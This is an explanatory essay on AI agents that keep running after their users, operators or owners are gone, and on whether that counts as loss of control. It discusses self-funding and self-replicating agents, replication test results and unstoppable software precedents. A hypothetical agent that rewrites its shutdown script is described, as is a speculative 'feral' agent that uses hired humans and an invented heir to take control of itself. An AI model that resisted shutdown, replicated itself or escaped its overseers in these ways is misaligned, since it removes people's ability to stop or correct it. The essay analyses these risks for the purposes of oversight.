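# AI systems that keep running without users, and whether that is a loss of control

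## What it means for an AI system to run without users

An AI system runs without users when it keeps operating although nobody asks it for anything or receives what it produces. The people may have moved to another product, lost their passwords, left the company or died. Ordinary software has long done this. For example, a web server may keep running at an address no one visits, or a backup job may keep copying files for a department that closed years ago. The situation is less familiar with AI systems because some of them choose their own next steps, hold passwords and spend money. Writers on AI risk use "loss of control" to mean that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is very costly or impossible. A system that keeps working after the people involved have gone can look like an example, but whether it is one depends on what is running and who is absent.

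### Models, systems and agents

A model is a file containing a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training has fixed. It does nothing until a program loads the weights and supplies an input, usually text. The computer then calculates an output and stops. Nothing carries over to the next calculation unless a program supplies it again. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey of agents that modify themselves, therefore describes a foundation model (the large general-purpose kind behind chatbots) as a "stateless inference engine".

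A system is one or more models together with the software that makes them usable, such as a chat window, content filters and a connection to a database. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools and memory, so that it takes many actions without a fresh human request for each. The survey represents an agent at time t as a pair, where θ is the model's weights and Σ is the scaffold, meaning the software around the model. The scaffold consists of prompts, memory, tools, and control logic such as routing, scheduling and safety constraints. Because the agent's behavior depends on both θ and Σ, a difference in Σ alone can make the same θ do nothing on one machine and send emails all night from another.

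*Memorix* (2026) describes a loop in which the model requests a tool and the runtime (the program that hosts the model) intercepts the request instead of showing it to a person. The runtime executes the function or command and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues from there. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) contrasts a bare model, which answers in one pass, with an agent, which gathers what it needs, acts, sees what happened and adjusts until the scaffold's control flow ends the loop.

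### What makes an agent act when nobody asks

That loop ends when the task ends, so something has to start the next task. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes the usual arrangement as an algorithm with one loop inside another. The outer loop runs indefinitely. It waits for an event, fetches the relevant memories, assembles the prompts and starts the inner loop, which calls the model and runs tools until it meets a stopping condition or reaches a maximum number of rounds. The outer loop then waits for the next event. The algorithm treats each event as the "user prompt", whatever caused it.

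Events other than a user's message can also start an AI system. The office assistant in *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), a paper on attacks against agents' memory, stays idle until its user types something, an email or calendar invitation arrives, or a scheduled time comes. Newsletters and meeting invitations keep reaching the mailbox of an employee who has left, and each one would start an assistant like this.

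A scheduled event needs no outsider to trigger it. OpenClaw, a program for running personal agents, has a timer called "heartbeat". By default it fires every 30 minutes (every hour with some kinds of account), day and night, and inserts a fixed text where a user's message would go. The text instructs the model to follow a checklist file if one exists, or else to reply with a short acknowledgement that nothing needs attention, which OpenClaw discards. By default, OpenClaw doesn't send more substantial replies to any chat channel either, until somebody configures a destination. At the 30-minute interval, the model can therefore run 48 times a day without a message reaching anyone. OpenClaw skips the run to save money if the checklist is empty, but if the file is missing, the run goes ahead and the model decides what to do. The agent software described in Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats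 (/heartbeat)* has a similar timer, which can wake an idle session without a new message.

Software that acts on such timers is working as designed. People install the timers because they want their mail watched while they sleep, and the software runs the same way whether its owner is asleep or never coming back. Acting without a request is therefore, on its own, very weak evidence that anything has gone wrong.

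Besides a trigger, an agent needs to know what it was doing. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys the stored material that provides this information: memories, lists of open tasks, permissions, credentials (passwords and access tokens) and the conditions under which to act. Ding and colleagues point out that a stored credential can grant access long after the user meant it to lapse. Instructions can persist in the same way. In the coding agents that *Memorix* describes, the runtime automatically loads rule files in full before the loop starts, so a departed colleague's rules apply at every start until someone edits the file. Researchers have paid more attention to accumulating such material than to withdrawing it. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues coded, which they say are not a complete census, 72 dealt with what allows a stored item to influence an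 action, and 27 offered a way to roll stored state back.

An agent also needs money to run. Every OpenClaw heartbeat is a full agent turn, and with the whole conversation history attached it can use around 100,000 tokens (the word fragments by which providers bill), compared with 2,000 to 5,000 in a fresh session. Someone's card or prepaid balance covers this, or the agent has its own funds. A run can fail if any of these ingredients is missing. Without a trigger, the agent waits indefinitely. If a password expires, the loop keeps running but the tools return errors. When the money runs out, a commercial provider refuses the next call.

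### Users, operators, owners and principals

People tend to call everyone on the human side of an AI system a "user". Suppose a housing association offers its tenants an agent for reporting repairs. The tenants are the users, because they ask the system for something or receive what it produces. The developer is the laboratory that trained the model. The operator is the software firm that runs the agent on its servers, holds the administrator's passwords and pays the computing bill. The association is the owner, because it bought the system. It is also the principal, the person or body on whose behalf an agent acts and whose instructions it should follow.

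Any of these parties can disappear while the others remain. If the association demolishes the building and the tenants move away, the agent receives no more messages, though every other party is still in place. If the laboratory closes, the agent works as before provided that the software firm keeps its own copy of the weights, but it fails at the next call if the firm rents the model over the internet. If the software firm closes, the association is still owner and principal, but the system runs only until the prepaid server contract ends, and the association may never have had the passwords. If the association goes bankrupt, a creditor may acquire the software but have no wishes about what the agent should do, which leaves the system with an owner but, in any useful sense, no principal.

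Often one person fills most of these roles, which makes an agent more fragile in one respect. Hu and Fangting (2026), in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, list four things a human principal does for an agent today: fund its wallet, provide its computing, set its objective and answer for the consequences. One death can remove all four. The paper is speculative design, built around an imaginary technical standard dated 2035, so its account of what abandoned agents would do is conjecture, but the distinctions it draws among absent principals do not depend on the fiction. A principal may die. A principal may also lose the cryptographic keys that give access to the agent, and so be alive but unable to instruct it. Or the principal may be a DAO, an organisation whose members govern it by voting on a blockchain, and the members may stop voting, although they could resume at any time. In all three cases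 the agent keeps running and paying from its wallet, so an observer cannot tell from its activity which one applies.

For most current agents, losing the operator matters more than losing the user. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes today's agents as typically "resource-dependent". They run for as long as a human operator supplies accounts, computing and means of payment, and closing the process or revoking the credentials halts them. The paper is mainly about the exception, an agent that earns enough to buy these things itself and so might keep running after its operator loses interest or disappears.

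### What "persistence" means

Writers on AI also use "persistence" to mean several different things, and it is easy to go from worrying about one to making a claim about another. Its plainest meaning is continued operation over time, which even a thermostat in an empty house has.

In computer security, persistence is an intruder's ability to get back into a machine after a restart or a change of password. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) applied this meaning to AI in *RepliBench*, a set of tests for whether an agent could copy itself across the internet. *RepliBench* counts persistence among the four capabilities such an agent would need, along with obtaining its own weights, installing itself on new machines, and acquiring money or computing power. It defines persistence as keeping access to the new machines and evading a return to human control for extended periods. This definition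 assumes that somebody wants the agent out, which is not true of the thermostat. Qu and colleagues use the word in a similar sense, for an agent that can move, copy or restart itself across different providers, so that no single party can easily shut it down.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an organisation that studies risks from advanced AI, apply the word "persistence" to harm. In their analysis of loss-of-control scenarios, persistence is the difficulty of interrupting a "harm trajectory". This covers both how hard it is to prevent the AI system from taking further harmful actions and how hard it is to interrupt the harmful process it has already begun. They compare interrupting that process to stopping a row of dominoes mid-fall, which doesn't require standing the fallen ones back up. By this definition, persistence can be extreme even after the AI system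 has stopped running, because a pathogen it released would keep spreading. A system could also run for decades without causing any harm to interrupt. Their chart of twelve scenarios therefore doesn't show how long a system would run. It also doesn't separately measure how hard each harm would be to stop, because Stix and colleagues used the same estimate of economic damage for persistence and severity.

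Ding and colleagues use "persist" in another sense, in which an agent persists if it retains information that shapes its later actions. An agent that runs only once a day meets this definition if it keeps its memory between runs. Running around the clock is not enough if the agent erases everything between requests. Because "persistence" has so many meanings, it is best to use the word on its own only for continued operation.

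### Four cases and three questions

Four invented cases pull these possibilities apart. None of them describes a real deployment, though the components are mostly ordinary.

The idle server is in a company's machine room, with a model loaded in memory and a program waiting for requests. The last request came months ago. No timer is set to run the model, so it computes nothing, though the machine draws power. The company still exists, pays the electricity bill and employs an administrator who has the password.

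The forgotten agent belongs to a similar company. A manager once set it up to collect competitors' prices each morning and email a report to a mailing list. The manager and everyone on the list have since left. The agent still runs on schedule, its stored login still works, and the company still pays for the model calls, so each day it sends a report that nobody reads. Someone in the IT department could switch it off but does not know it exists.

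The self-funding agent trades on online markets and pays for its computing with the proceeds. The woman who launched it has died. She told nobody about it and left nobody the keys, so it has no living owner, but it still follows the objective she wrote. Nobody has tried to stop it, so it has never interfered with an attempt to do so.

The resisting agent acts to prevent its own shutdown. It may or may not have users. In the clearest example, it has many users and its operator is at the keyboard. The operator starts a routine shutdown, and the agent, which has permission to edit files on the machine, rewrites the shutdown script so that the command does nothing.

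Three questions apply to each case, and each needs different evidence. Has anyone lost control of the system? Does the system resist oversight, by making people less likely to succeed when they try to monitor, correct or stop it? Is it pursuing a dangerous goal? Answering the first requires knowing who could still redirect or stop the system, and what effort or losses that would involve. The evidence of resistance, if there is any, is in what the system does when someone tries to oversee it, or in preparations it makes beforehand. A dangerous goal is harder to establish from outside, because a system patiently pursuing one can produce the same logs for months as a system running a harmless routine.

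## How a system loses its users and what keeps it running

People leave an AI system in different ways, and each way leaves different bills, passwords and contracts in place. Most abandoned systems eventually halt, often without anyone deciding to stop them. For example, a payment card expires or a provider closes an account, and the next model call fails. A system that keeps running for years has avoided several such halts, usually for mundane reasons such as a subscription that renews automatically.

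### What normally halts an abandoned system

In the mildest case, people no longer need the system but its operator is still there. Suppose a city council sets up an agent to sort residents' comments on a planned tram line, and the comments stop once the line opens. The council still has the passwords and the budget, so the agent's credentials stay valid and its payments go through. Such a system usually ends when somebody questions the charge on an invoice and cancels it. Automatic renewal makes that less likely, particularly when the charge is a small part of a large bill. The agent may also halt because the laboratory that serves its model over the internet retires that version. Many operators avoid this by requesting whichever version is newest.

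When an employee leaves, a careful employer closes the person's account, and any program that logs in through it loses access the same day. The forgotten agent would have stopped then if its manager had given it a personal login. Companies avoid personal logins for programs like payroll, which would otherwise fail when an accountant resigned. They create service accounts, which belong to a program instead of a person, and issue access keys with no expiry date. These accounts and keys also let the forgotten agent keep producing a price report that nobody reads.

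A bankrupt company stops paying its suppliers. Its hosting provider suspends the servers and later deletes the data, and its web addresses expire at the next renewal date. Copies of its software on customers' own machines are unaffected. The rented servers may also stay on if the liquidator, the official who sells off a bankrupt firm's assets, keeps paying for them because a working service sells for more. The liquidator can then stop the system, but may not know what it does.

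After an individual owner dies, the bank freezes the account once somebody reports the death. The next charge fails, and the provider suspends the service. A cryptocurrency wallet doesn't depend on a bank. Anyone who holds its secret key can spend from it, and an agent can store the key among its own files. Qu and colleagues point out that such a wallet needs no verified human identity and that the network's own rules give nobody a way to disable it. Hu and Fangting note that the key doesn't expire when its owner dies. In their account, an agent that pays from such a wallet stops only when it runs out of money, and even then anyone could revive it decades later by sending it more.

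An owner who loses the key to a program's wallet can't withdraw its funds, but can still end the program with the administrator's password to the machine it runs on. Some designs leave the owner with less control. Hu and Fangting describe agents that run in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. The agent generates its keys inside, so nobody, including the person who deployed it, can extract them or sign instructions in its place, though whoever has the machine can still unplug it.

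A group can also stop acting as an owner without any member dying. An ordinary club's bank eventually asks for the signatures of current officers, and payments stop if the club no longer elects any. In a DAO, a program makes the payments. If each month's budget needs a new vote, the DAO's agent runs out of money soon after the members lose interest. If the members once approved payments with no end date, the payments continue until the members vote to stop them. Many DAOs count a vote only when a minimum share of members takes part, so the few who still vote may be unable to switch the agent off even if they all want to.

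### Four levels of independence

These halts work on only some agents. Qu and colleagues use the term "self-sovereign agent" for an AI system that obtains and spends its own resources, keeps itself running, and plans and acts without continuing human participation. They place it at the end of a four-level scale.

| Level | What the agent can do | What still stops it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carries out long tasks with tools, while a sponsor supplies the accounts, computing and means of payment | Ending the process or revoking its credentials |
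| 2. Economically self-sustained | Holds money, buys services and earns at least as much as it spends | Closing its server or an account it depends on, whatever its balance |
| 3. Replication-persistent | Rents new machines, transfers its keys, memory and policies to them, and resumes work | Removing copies faster than new ones start |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also revises its own strategies, tools and code, tests the changes and installs them | Nothing that a single provider or authority can do alone |

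The self-funding agent, whose owner died without passing on the keys, is at level 2 if it runs on one rented server. Its earnings only protect it from being shut down over an unpaid bill. The hosting company could still close the account, however much money the agent has.

To reach level 3, an agent has to rent computing without a person's name and bank account. Qu and colleagues list services that already make this easier, including OpenRouter, which sells access to many models and accepts cryptocurrency. They also describe three ways of dividing money among an agent's copies. Each copy may have an independent wallet, which gives the developer no financial hold on it. All copies may draw on one shared wallet, which the developer can empty to halt them. Or each copy may keep a private wallet and pay part of its surplus, as a tax, into a second wallet it shares with the developer. Qu and colleagues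 expect the shared and taxed arrangements to appear first, because developers want the profit. However, the developer can halt the copies by emptying a shared wallet only while still around to do it. If the developer dies, the copies can go on spending from it.

Qu and colleagues argue that self-sovereign agents are possible in the near term because wallets, cloud rental, paid online work and automatic code updates already exist. They acknowledge that nobody has yet combined these parts into a fully self-sovereign agent. One weak point is self-modification, since an agent that tries to improve itself can get worse at things it previously did well. Another is money, and they specify exactly what an agent would have to achieve financially.

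### Whether an agent can pay its own way

An agent enters level 2 when it meets a break-even condition over some chosen period, such as a week:

E[R] ≥ C(inference) + C(tools) + C(cloud) + C(transactions) + C(retries)

E[R] is expected revenue, the average of what the agent might earn, weighted by the likelihood of each outcome. The costs are inference (running the model), tools (paid outside services), cloud (renting servers and storage), transactions (fees for moving cryptocurrency), and retries (money wasted on failed attempts).

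Qu and colleagues cite figures from two different systems that give a sense of the scale of an agent's income and running costs. One agent's developer reported that it had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or roughly ten cents a post. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, says that its M2.5 model can run for about $1 an hour in some configurations. Running it for all 168 hours of a week would cost about $168, leaving about $32 of the $200 for tools, hosting, fees and failures. If revenue fell by 16%, nothing would be left for those expenses. Nobody has shown that the blogging agent could have earned the same amount with the cheaper model, so this calculation illustrates how an agent might cover its costs but doesn't show that any agent does.

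Qu and colleagues reply to doubts about profitability that an agent need not work all the time or be good at everything. At $1 an hour, a 40-hour week costs $40, and an agent could stay in one narrow trade that pays. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that self-funding is impossible, but it doesn't make a narrow trade dependable. The blogging income, for example, came through a platform that could change its terms. According to the same paper, most existing agents with their own wallets depend on a single source of income, typically issuing meme coins (joke cryptocurrencies).

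How long an agent keeps running depends on its savings as well as its income. An agent that breaks even on average can still run out of money in a bad month if it has no reserve, and a large reserve can keep a money-losing agent running for a long time. If the dead woman's trading agent began with $10,000 and lost $50 a week after all costs, it would run for 200 weeks, nearly four years, without ever being self-sustaining. Someone who found it in its third year couldn't infer from its survival that it was covering its costs.

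### What agents can manage at present

Qu and colleagues cite a top score of 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index to show how far agents are from earning a living. The index tests AI agents on 240 projects that professionals on the freelance platform Upwork had completed for pay, including architecture, animation, audio work and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The 2.5% figure is out of date. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* now lists a top score of 15.8%, for Anthropic's Fable 5, followed by 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5.

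The models achieved those scores under favourable conditions. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, each model had up to 24 hours per project, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a powerful graphics processor when the task needed one. A second agent criticised the work and sent it back for revision. The spending limit was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to use.

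A rough calculation from the scores and prices suggests that the strongest models could be close to covering the cost of their own computation. The average project had earned its human freelancer about $630. An agent that took on such projects at random and received the full fee for 15.8% of them would earn about $100 per attempt, against a spending limit of $150. For Opus 4.8, the same calculation gives about $50, which equals its limit. The Center for AI Safety set the limits so that most projects would finish below them, so actual spending may have been lower than these expected earnings.

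The index leaves out much of what a real freelancer has to do. It excludes projects that require direct contact with the client, and the agents didn't have to find customers, agree a price or collect payment. With a 15.8% success rate, an agent fails about five times for each success, and few clients or platforms would put up with that. Half the projects paid $200 or less, so an agent that succeeded mostly on the low-paid ones would earn far less than $100 per attempt. It might do better by choosing its work, because when the index began, the successes clustered in a few areas such as sound effects, logos and report writing.

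Choosing well requires an agent to recognise its own bad work, and the Center for AI Safety found agents poor at this. An automated judge it built from a leading model accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator, but the 3D model was malformed. An employer who opened the file would have caught this, but an agent with no employer would send the work out and lose the client.

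Newer models have not closed the gap, at least on one organisation's work. Epoch AI, a research institute, tested models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on the scoring guide. A later round included their successors, and none of the six models tested met the standard Epoch applies to an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Clients generally pay for finished work, so an agent that depends on fees to keep running would earn little from tasks it only partly completes.

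Some developers have nevertheless built agents meant to support themselves financially. COAI Research's *Position* discusses Automaton, an open-source project whose makers claim that it can earn its own existence and copy itself without needing a human. Its slogan, that if it cannot pay, it stops existing, describes the spending rule but is not evidence that any copy has made a profit. In *79 days, $2370 spent, $50 earned*, the blogger samiopenlife claims to be an AI agent and to have recovered about two cents of every dollar spent. The figures are unverified and come from a single blog, but they contrast with the $200 week and, if correct, mean that somebody else has been paying the difference.

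An agent at level 3 needs to be able to copy itself, and models have become better at this in laboratory tests. When AISI published its replication tests in 2025, models could often rent servers and handle cryptocurrency. They failed completely at the kind of identity checks banks use, and they had trouble setting up a copy of an agent that would keep working. Success rates on the institute's tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in the two years to late 2025, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. The institute still considered success in real-world conditions unlikely, partly because models struggled to gain and keep access to new computers. It had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

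The AI Security Institute tests the parts of replication separately and in simplified settings. A model that fails a necessary part probably can't replicate, but a model that passes every part might still fail to combine them against real defences. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses results from the third quarter of 2025, so current models would probably score higher.

AISI tests whether a model can steal its own weights from a protected server. This is one of the harder tests, but it may matter less for an ordinary agent than it first appears. An agent that uses a freely downloadable model doesn't need to steal them, and one that rents its model over the internet only has to copy the surrounding software, memory and keys. The renting agent still depends on the provider, which can refuse its calls.

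For now, when an AI system runs for years without users, someone is most likely still paying for it. A forgotten agent does not need to earn income or be able to copy itself, because the company's accounts department pays its bill every month.

### What to do with an agent whose owner has died

Hu and Fangting imagine a future in which money is no longer the obstacle. Their *Agent Inheritance Protocol* is a work of speculative design that invents an object from that future to examine the problems it would raise. The object is an imaginary standard for Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs as well as recording payments. They present the standard in an exact imitation of the official registry's web page.

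The agents in this future have their money and identity on a blockchain, a ledger copied identically across thousands of independent computers. Those computers also run small programs called smart contracts, many of which nobody can change after deployment, including the people who wrote them. An agent's language model is far too large to run this way, so the agent buys its model calls from networks of computers that sell them by contract. Hu and Fangting call an agent that has lost its principal "feral", after domestic animals that establish themselves in the wild. The word is also legally relevant because a feral animal, unlike a domestic one, has no owner who is responsible for the harm it does.

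They see three options for such an agent. Society could terminate it, but they say that infrastructure built to be unstoppable has no off switch. Society could emancipate it, which means accepting that no person is responsible for its conduct. Or a human could inherit it, which the imaginary standard requires. Under that standard, every agent must have a human owner or a community that governs it. An owner names an heir in advance, and when a registry confirms the owner's death, the heir has a limited time to claim the agent. If the heir does nothing, verified humans vote on a new owner. If too few vote, the agent passes to a commons under collective management.

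Hu and Fangting then describe attacks on their own proposal. A thief could bribe witnesses to register a living owner as dead and so take over her agents. Someone with a dead owner's keys could hide the death and keep collecting the income. Worst of all, if a valuable agent passes automatically to an heir when its owner dies, the heir has a reason to kill the owner. Hu and Fangting add safeguards, such as several independent witnesses and a period in which the supposedly dead owner can object. In the last attack they consider, the agent hires people to pass identity checks on its behalf, invents a human heir and gains control of itself through that heir. They also admit that nobody can force an agent's developer to adopt the standard.

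The argument is weakest where it rejects termination. That rejection is plausible for a smart contract but much less so for a whole agent, because somebody's machine has to run the model, and the owner of that machine can stop selling it computing time. The agent might switch to another seller, but only if that seller doesn't know or doesn't care what it is hosting. The dead woman's trading agent runs on a single rented server, so it could be terminated by emailing the hosting company. Inheritance would give the agent a legal owner but not necessarily more supervision, since an heir could claim it and keep the income without ever looking at what it does.

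### Software that has already outlasted its makers' control

This problem has already occurred in ordinary software, as in the three cases below, none of which involves AI. In the first, the operators abandoned a working program. In the other two, the people responsible were reachable but could not change what they had released.

Conficker is a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. It began spreading among Windows machines in November 2008 and infected millions of them. Every day each copy calculated a list of web addresses and checked some of them for instructions, so its makers could take command by registering just one address on the list. Early versions generated 250 addresses a day, and a later one generated 50,000. Security researchers, software companies and the organizations that manage web addresses formed the Conficker Working Group, calculated the same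 lists in advance, and registered or blocked the addresses. Many infected machines then contacted the group's servers and received no instructions.

The working group's intervention cut Conficker off from most of its makers' commands without removing it. The makers could still reach some copies, because a later version passed updates directly between infected machines, and in April 2009 they used that route to install spam software. The copies accepted only instructions signed with the makers' secret key, so the working group couldn't order them to delete themselves. Eventually the makers abandoned the network. Six years after the intervention, nearly a million machines still carried the worm, although Microsoft had released a patch for the underlying flaw before the worm appeared. Each copy stopped only when somebody cleaned or scrapped the computer. The owners of the infected machines paid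 for the electricity, so Conficker didn't need to earn money to keep running.

The DAO, launched in 2016, was an investment fund made up of smart contracts on Ethereum. Investors had put in cryptocurrency worth about $150 million by June, when an attacker used a flaw in the code to move roughly a third of it into a separate account. The fund's creators could see this happening but could not alter the contracts. A rule in the code prevented the attacker from withdrawing the money for about four weeks. In that time, Ethereum's developers wrote a new version of the network's software that transferred the money to a contract where investors could reclaim it. Most of the network adopted the new version in July. A minority refused on principle and continued the old ledger, which still exists as Ethereum Classic.

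Hu and Fangting cite The DAO to show how hard it is to halt even one contract, since stopping it took a disputed change to the entire Ethereum network. The episode is also evidence against calling such software unstoppable, because people run the computers and enough of them agreed to override the code. But a very large sum was at stake, and Ethereum was only a year old, with a small community. An obscure agent that lost a few thousand dollars of other people's money would probably not get the same attention.

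Tornado Cash has proved more durable. It is a service on Ethereum that pools many users' deposits to hide where each withdrawal came from. In 2020 its developers gave up their power to change its main contracts. Two years later the US Treasury sanctioned the service, saying that criminals, including North Korean hackers, had used it to launder money. The contracts kept working, but the service's website went offline, the code-hosting site GitHub removed its repositories, and Circle, which issues a digital currency pegged to the dollar, froze the coins held at the sanctioned addresses. Use of the service fell sharply. Hu and Fangting expect controls on feral agents to take the same form, which they describe as "quarantine rather than culling".

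In November 2024 a US appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its authority by sanctioning the unchangeable contracts. The law lets the government block foreign property, and the judges held that software which nobody can own, control or keep others from using isn't property. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. Courts have had more effect on the service's developers, though convicting them gave nobody the means to switch off the contracts. A Dutch court convicted Alexey Pertsev of money laundering in May 2024 and sentenced him to more than five years in prison. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on two other charges.

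## Whether the absence of users is a loss of control

A system without users is out of control, the argument goes, because a system is under control only if someone sets its goals, and a system that has lost its users and its principals has no such person. If the argument works, it covers the forgotten agent, which emails a daily price report to a mailing list whose members have all left, and the trading agent whose owner has died. Whether it works depends on what "control" means, and reports, laws and engineering manuals define it differently.

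### Control as setting and achieving goals

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) give the first premise its fullest support in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. They complain that even people who write at length about losing control of AI seldom explain what control is. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals "that are not a foregone conclusion" and to achieve them reliably. An entity sets the goals, and it may be a person, a company or something looser such as a research community. A system is whatever the entity uses to achieve them. If a woman wants her office at 20°C, she is the entity, and the thermostat and boiler are the system. The definition excludes goals that will be met without any action, so wanting the sun to rise does not count as controlling the sunrise.

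Control in this sense has four requirements. The entity must be able to set goals and to replace those that fail or stop being useful. The system must run a control loop, in which it repeatedly senses its surroundings, decides what to do, and acts. It also needs enough capacity to cope with its surroundings. A boiler too weak for a blizzard fails this requirement, as does a thermostat that takes one reading a year. Finally, if parts of the system have their own goals, those goals must not undermine the larger one. Chin and colleagues say that the entity has lost some control if any requirement is unmet.

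The absence of people most directly affects the ability to set goals. Chin and colleagues treat a complete inability to set goals as the most severe failure of this kind. A truck driver who dies at the wheel has lost this ability because the driver no longer exists. A patient in a coma and a government that cannot pass any legislation have also lost it, but they still exist and may recover. The owner of the trading agent is in the same position as the driver, while a DAO whose members have stopped voting is in the same position as the government.

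This supports the argument less than it seems to. Chin and colleagues treat control as something an entity has over its own goals, and any claim that control was lost must specify who lost it and at what level. The trading agent's owner lost control of the agent when she died, but she also lost control of her garden and her bank account, and the agent didn't cause any of these losses. The company that rents out her server has lost no control, since it still sets and achieves its own goals. Chin and colleagues add that a loss of control need not cause harm, just as a broken thermostat doesn't necessarily freeze the people in the building. Their theory therefore supports the claim that the dead woman no longer controls her agent, but it doesn't establish that the agent is beyond everyone else's control, which is what worries most writers on AI risk.

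They also allow an AI system to count as an entity if its behavior is sufficiently goal-directed, whether or not it is conscious. A trading agent that chooses its markets and revises its tactics sets some of its own lesser goals, so "nobody controls it" has to mean that no person does.

### Changed reasons and responsible people

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offer a different kind of support in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons, in which diplomats and campaigners demanded it without agreeing on what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven based their definition on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which a person controls an action if the process that produces it is the person's own and responds to reasons.

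"Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems" sets two conditions for such control. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its situation. Tracing requires its conduct to be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands what the system can do and appreciates their own responsibility for it. Someone who presses an approval button without understanding what they are approving does not provide meaningful control, but a system can meet both conditions while nobody is operating it.

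The forgotten agent fails the tracking condition. The manager wanted the report because her team used it to set prices. That reason disappeared with the team, but the agent still sends the report. Her departure alone didn't cause the failure. If she had given the agent an end date, or made it stop after a month in which nobody opened its emails, it would have responded to the change without any more people around.

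Tracing gives a less clear result. This morning's email leads back to the manager, who understood what she had set up. But she has left, and nobody now at the company understands the agent or accepts responsibility for it. The trading agent leads back to a woman who can no longer answer for what it does.

This gives the argument real support, though for a demanding kind of control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven asked what would justify delegating serious decisions, including lethal ones, to a machine. A pension program that keeps paying a dead man because nobody reported his death also fails to track the reason for paying him, but that is an administrative failure, and the pension office can still stop the payments once it learns of the death.

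### Control that nobody is using

A parked car whose owner is asleep upstairs is not out of control, because she could come down and drive it. Exercised control means that someone is watching and directing a system. Available control means that someone could redirect or stop it without unacceptable effort or harm, even if nobody is doing so. The car is under available control only. The argument from absent users appears to depend on exercised control, since its first premise is that someone sets the goals. If the ability to set them is enough, the absence of a user does little to show that control has been lost.

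Most definitions support the objection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines control in its glossary as an ability to influence a system's behavior in a desired way, including the ability to adjust or halt it when it acts in unwanted ways. People can keep this ability for years without using it.

Chin and colleagues also define control as an ability. They call it "an active state" that requires someone or something to perform actions, but they say this to exclude success by pure luck, and elsewhere they deny that control means directing every component all the time. A shepherd with a dog controls the flock without steering each sheep. Their control loop also allows a decision to do nothing. A car owner who looks out of the window, sees that all is well and goes back to bed has sensed the car's state and decided to leave it alone.

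They also state this formally. Let g be a goal and s a system for achieving it. The function f(g, s) returns "yes" if the goal is plausible and the system can achieve it reliably. An entity is in control of goal g if it has some system s available for which f(g, s) = yes. If the company with the idle server wants to be able to switch it off, the administrator and his password are a suitable s, even if he never touches the machine.

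A parked car does nothing, whereas an agent acts, and a defender of the argument might say this difference matters. But a heating system also acts, burning gas while its owners are on holiday, and it remains under their control as long as they can turn it off from a phone or ask a neighbor to do it.

The objection also exposes a weakness in the second premise, which is about systems with neither users nor principals. People often apply it to systems that have only lost their users. The forgotten agent still has an owner that pays for it and could give it orders. Its empty mailing list means that no one reads its report, but we can't infer from this that no one could stop it.

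### Where nobody knows, or nobody has the keys

Available control is harder to defend when the person who could switch a system off doesn't know it is running. Suppose a family inherits a safe, and the combination is on a card in a drawer that none of them has opened. Everything they need to open the safe is in the house, but they would first need a reason to search for the combination.

The company's IT department is in the same position with the forgotten agent, because it has administrator's rights but doesn't know the agent exists. At a small firm, someone who became suspicious could probably find the agent in an afternoon from the model provider's invoice, the daily login or the outgoing email. At a firm with tens of thousands of service accounts, the search might take weeks. Not knowing about the agent therefore makes control harder but doesn't remove it. The company can't set itself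 the goal of stopping an agent it has never heard of, but it can set the broader goal of stopping software that nobody uses. By Chin and colleagues' formula, it is in control of that goal if it has an effective way of finding such software, such as a yearly audit of its accounts.

The faster harm builds up, the less time a search can take before control is no longer available. An agent that only produces a price report can safely run for another month. If the same agent could change prices on the company's website, one bad morning might cost more than years of unread reports, and a yearly audit would be too infrequent to help.

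*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere et al., 2025) applies a method that other engineers developed for safety-critical industries. The method models an organization and its machines as a control structure. A controller sends commands to a process through an actuator, and sensors report the results back to the controller. If the process moves outside limits called safety constraints, engineers look for the part of the structure that failed. In this model, the forgotten agent would have no human controller, and nobody would receive its reports. It could still stay within its safety constraints for years, because collecting prices is harmless.

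Barrett and colleagues say that they have not yet fully addressed systems with no single controller, so their framework doesn't settle whether the absence of users is a loss of control. They do report a relevant dispute. The more common view is that a loss of control is a hazardous state, which may or may not lead to harm. Another view is that losing control of an AI system is a psychological harm in itself, whatever follows. An agent with no one in control fits the first view easily but the second less clearly, because it is hard to see who suffers the psychological harm when nobody knows that the agent exists.

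The trading agent's case is different because a key is missing, so nobody can give the agent a new objective. The hosting company can still stop it by closing its account. Whether that counts as control depends on whether the agent needs to be stopped or redirected. If it starts to lose other people's money, stopping it is probably enough. If it manages a fund that the woman's children depend on, they need someone who can change its instructions, and shutting down the server would help them little.

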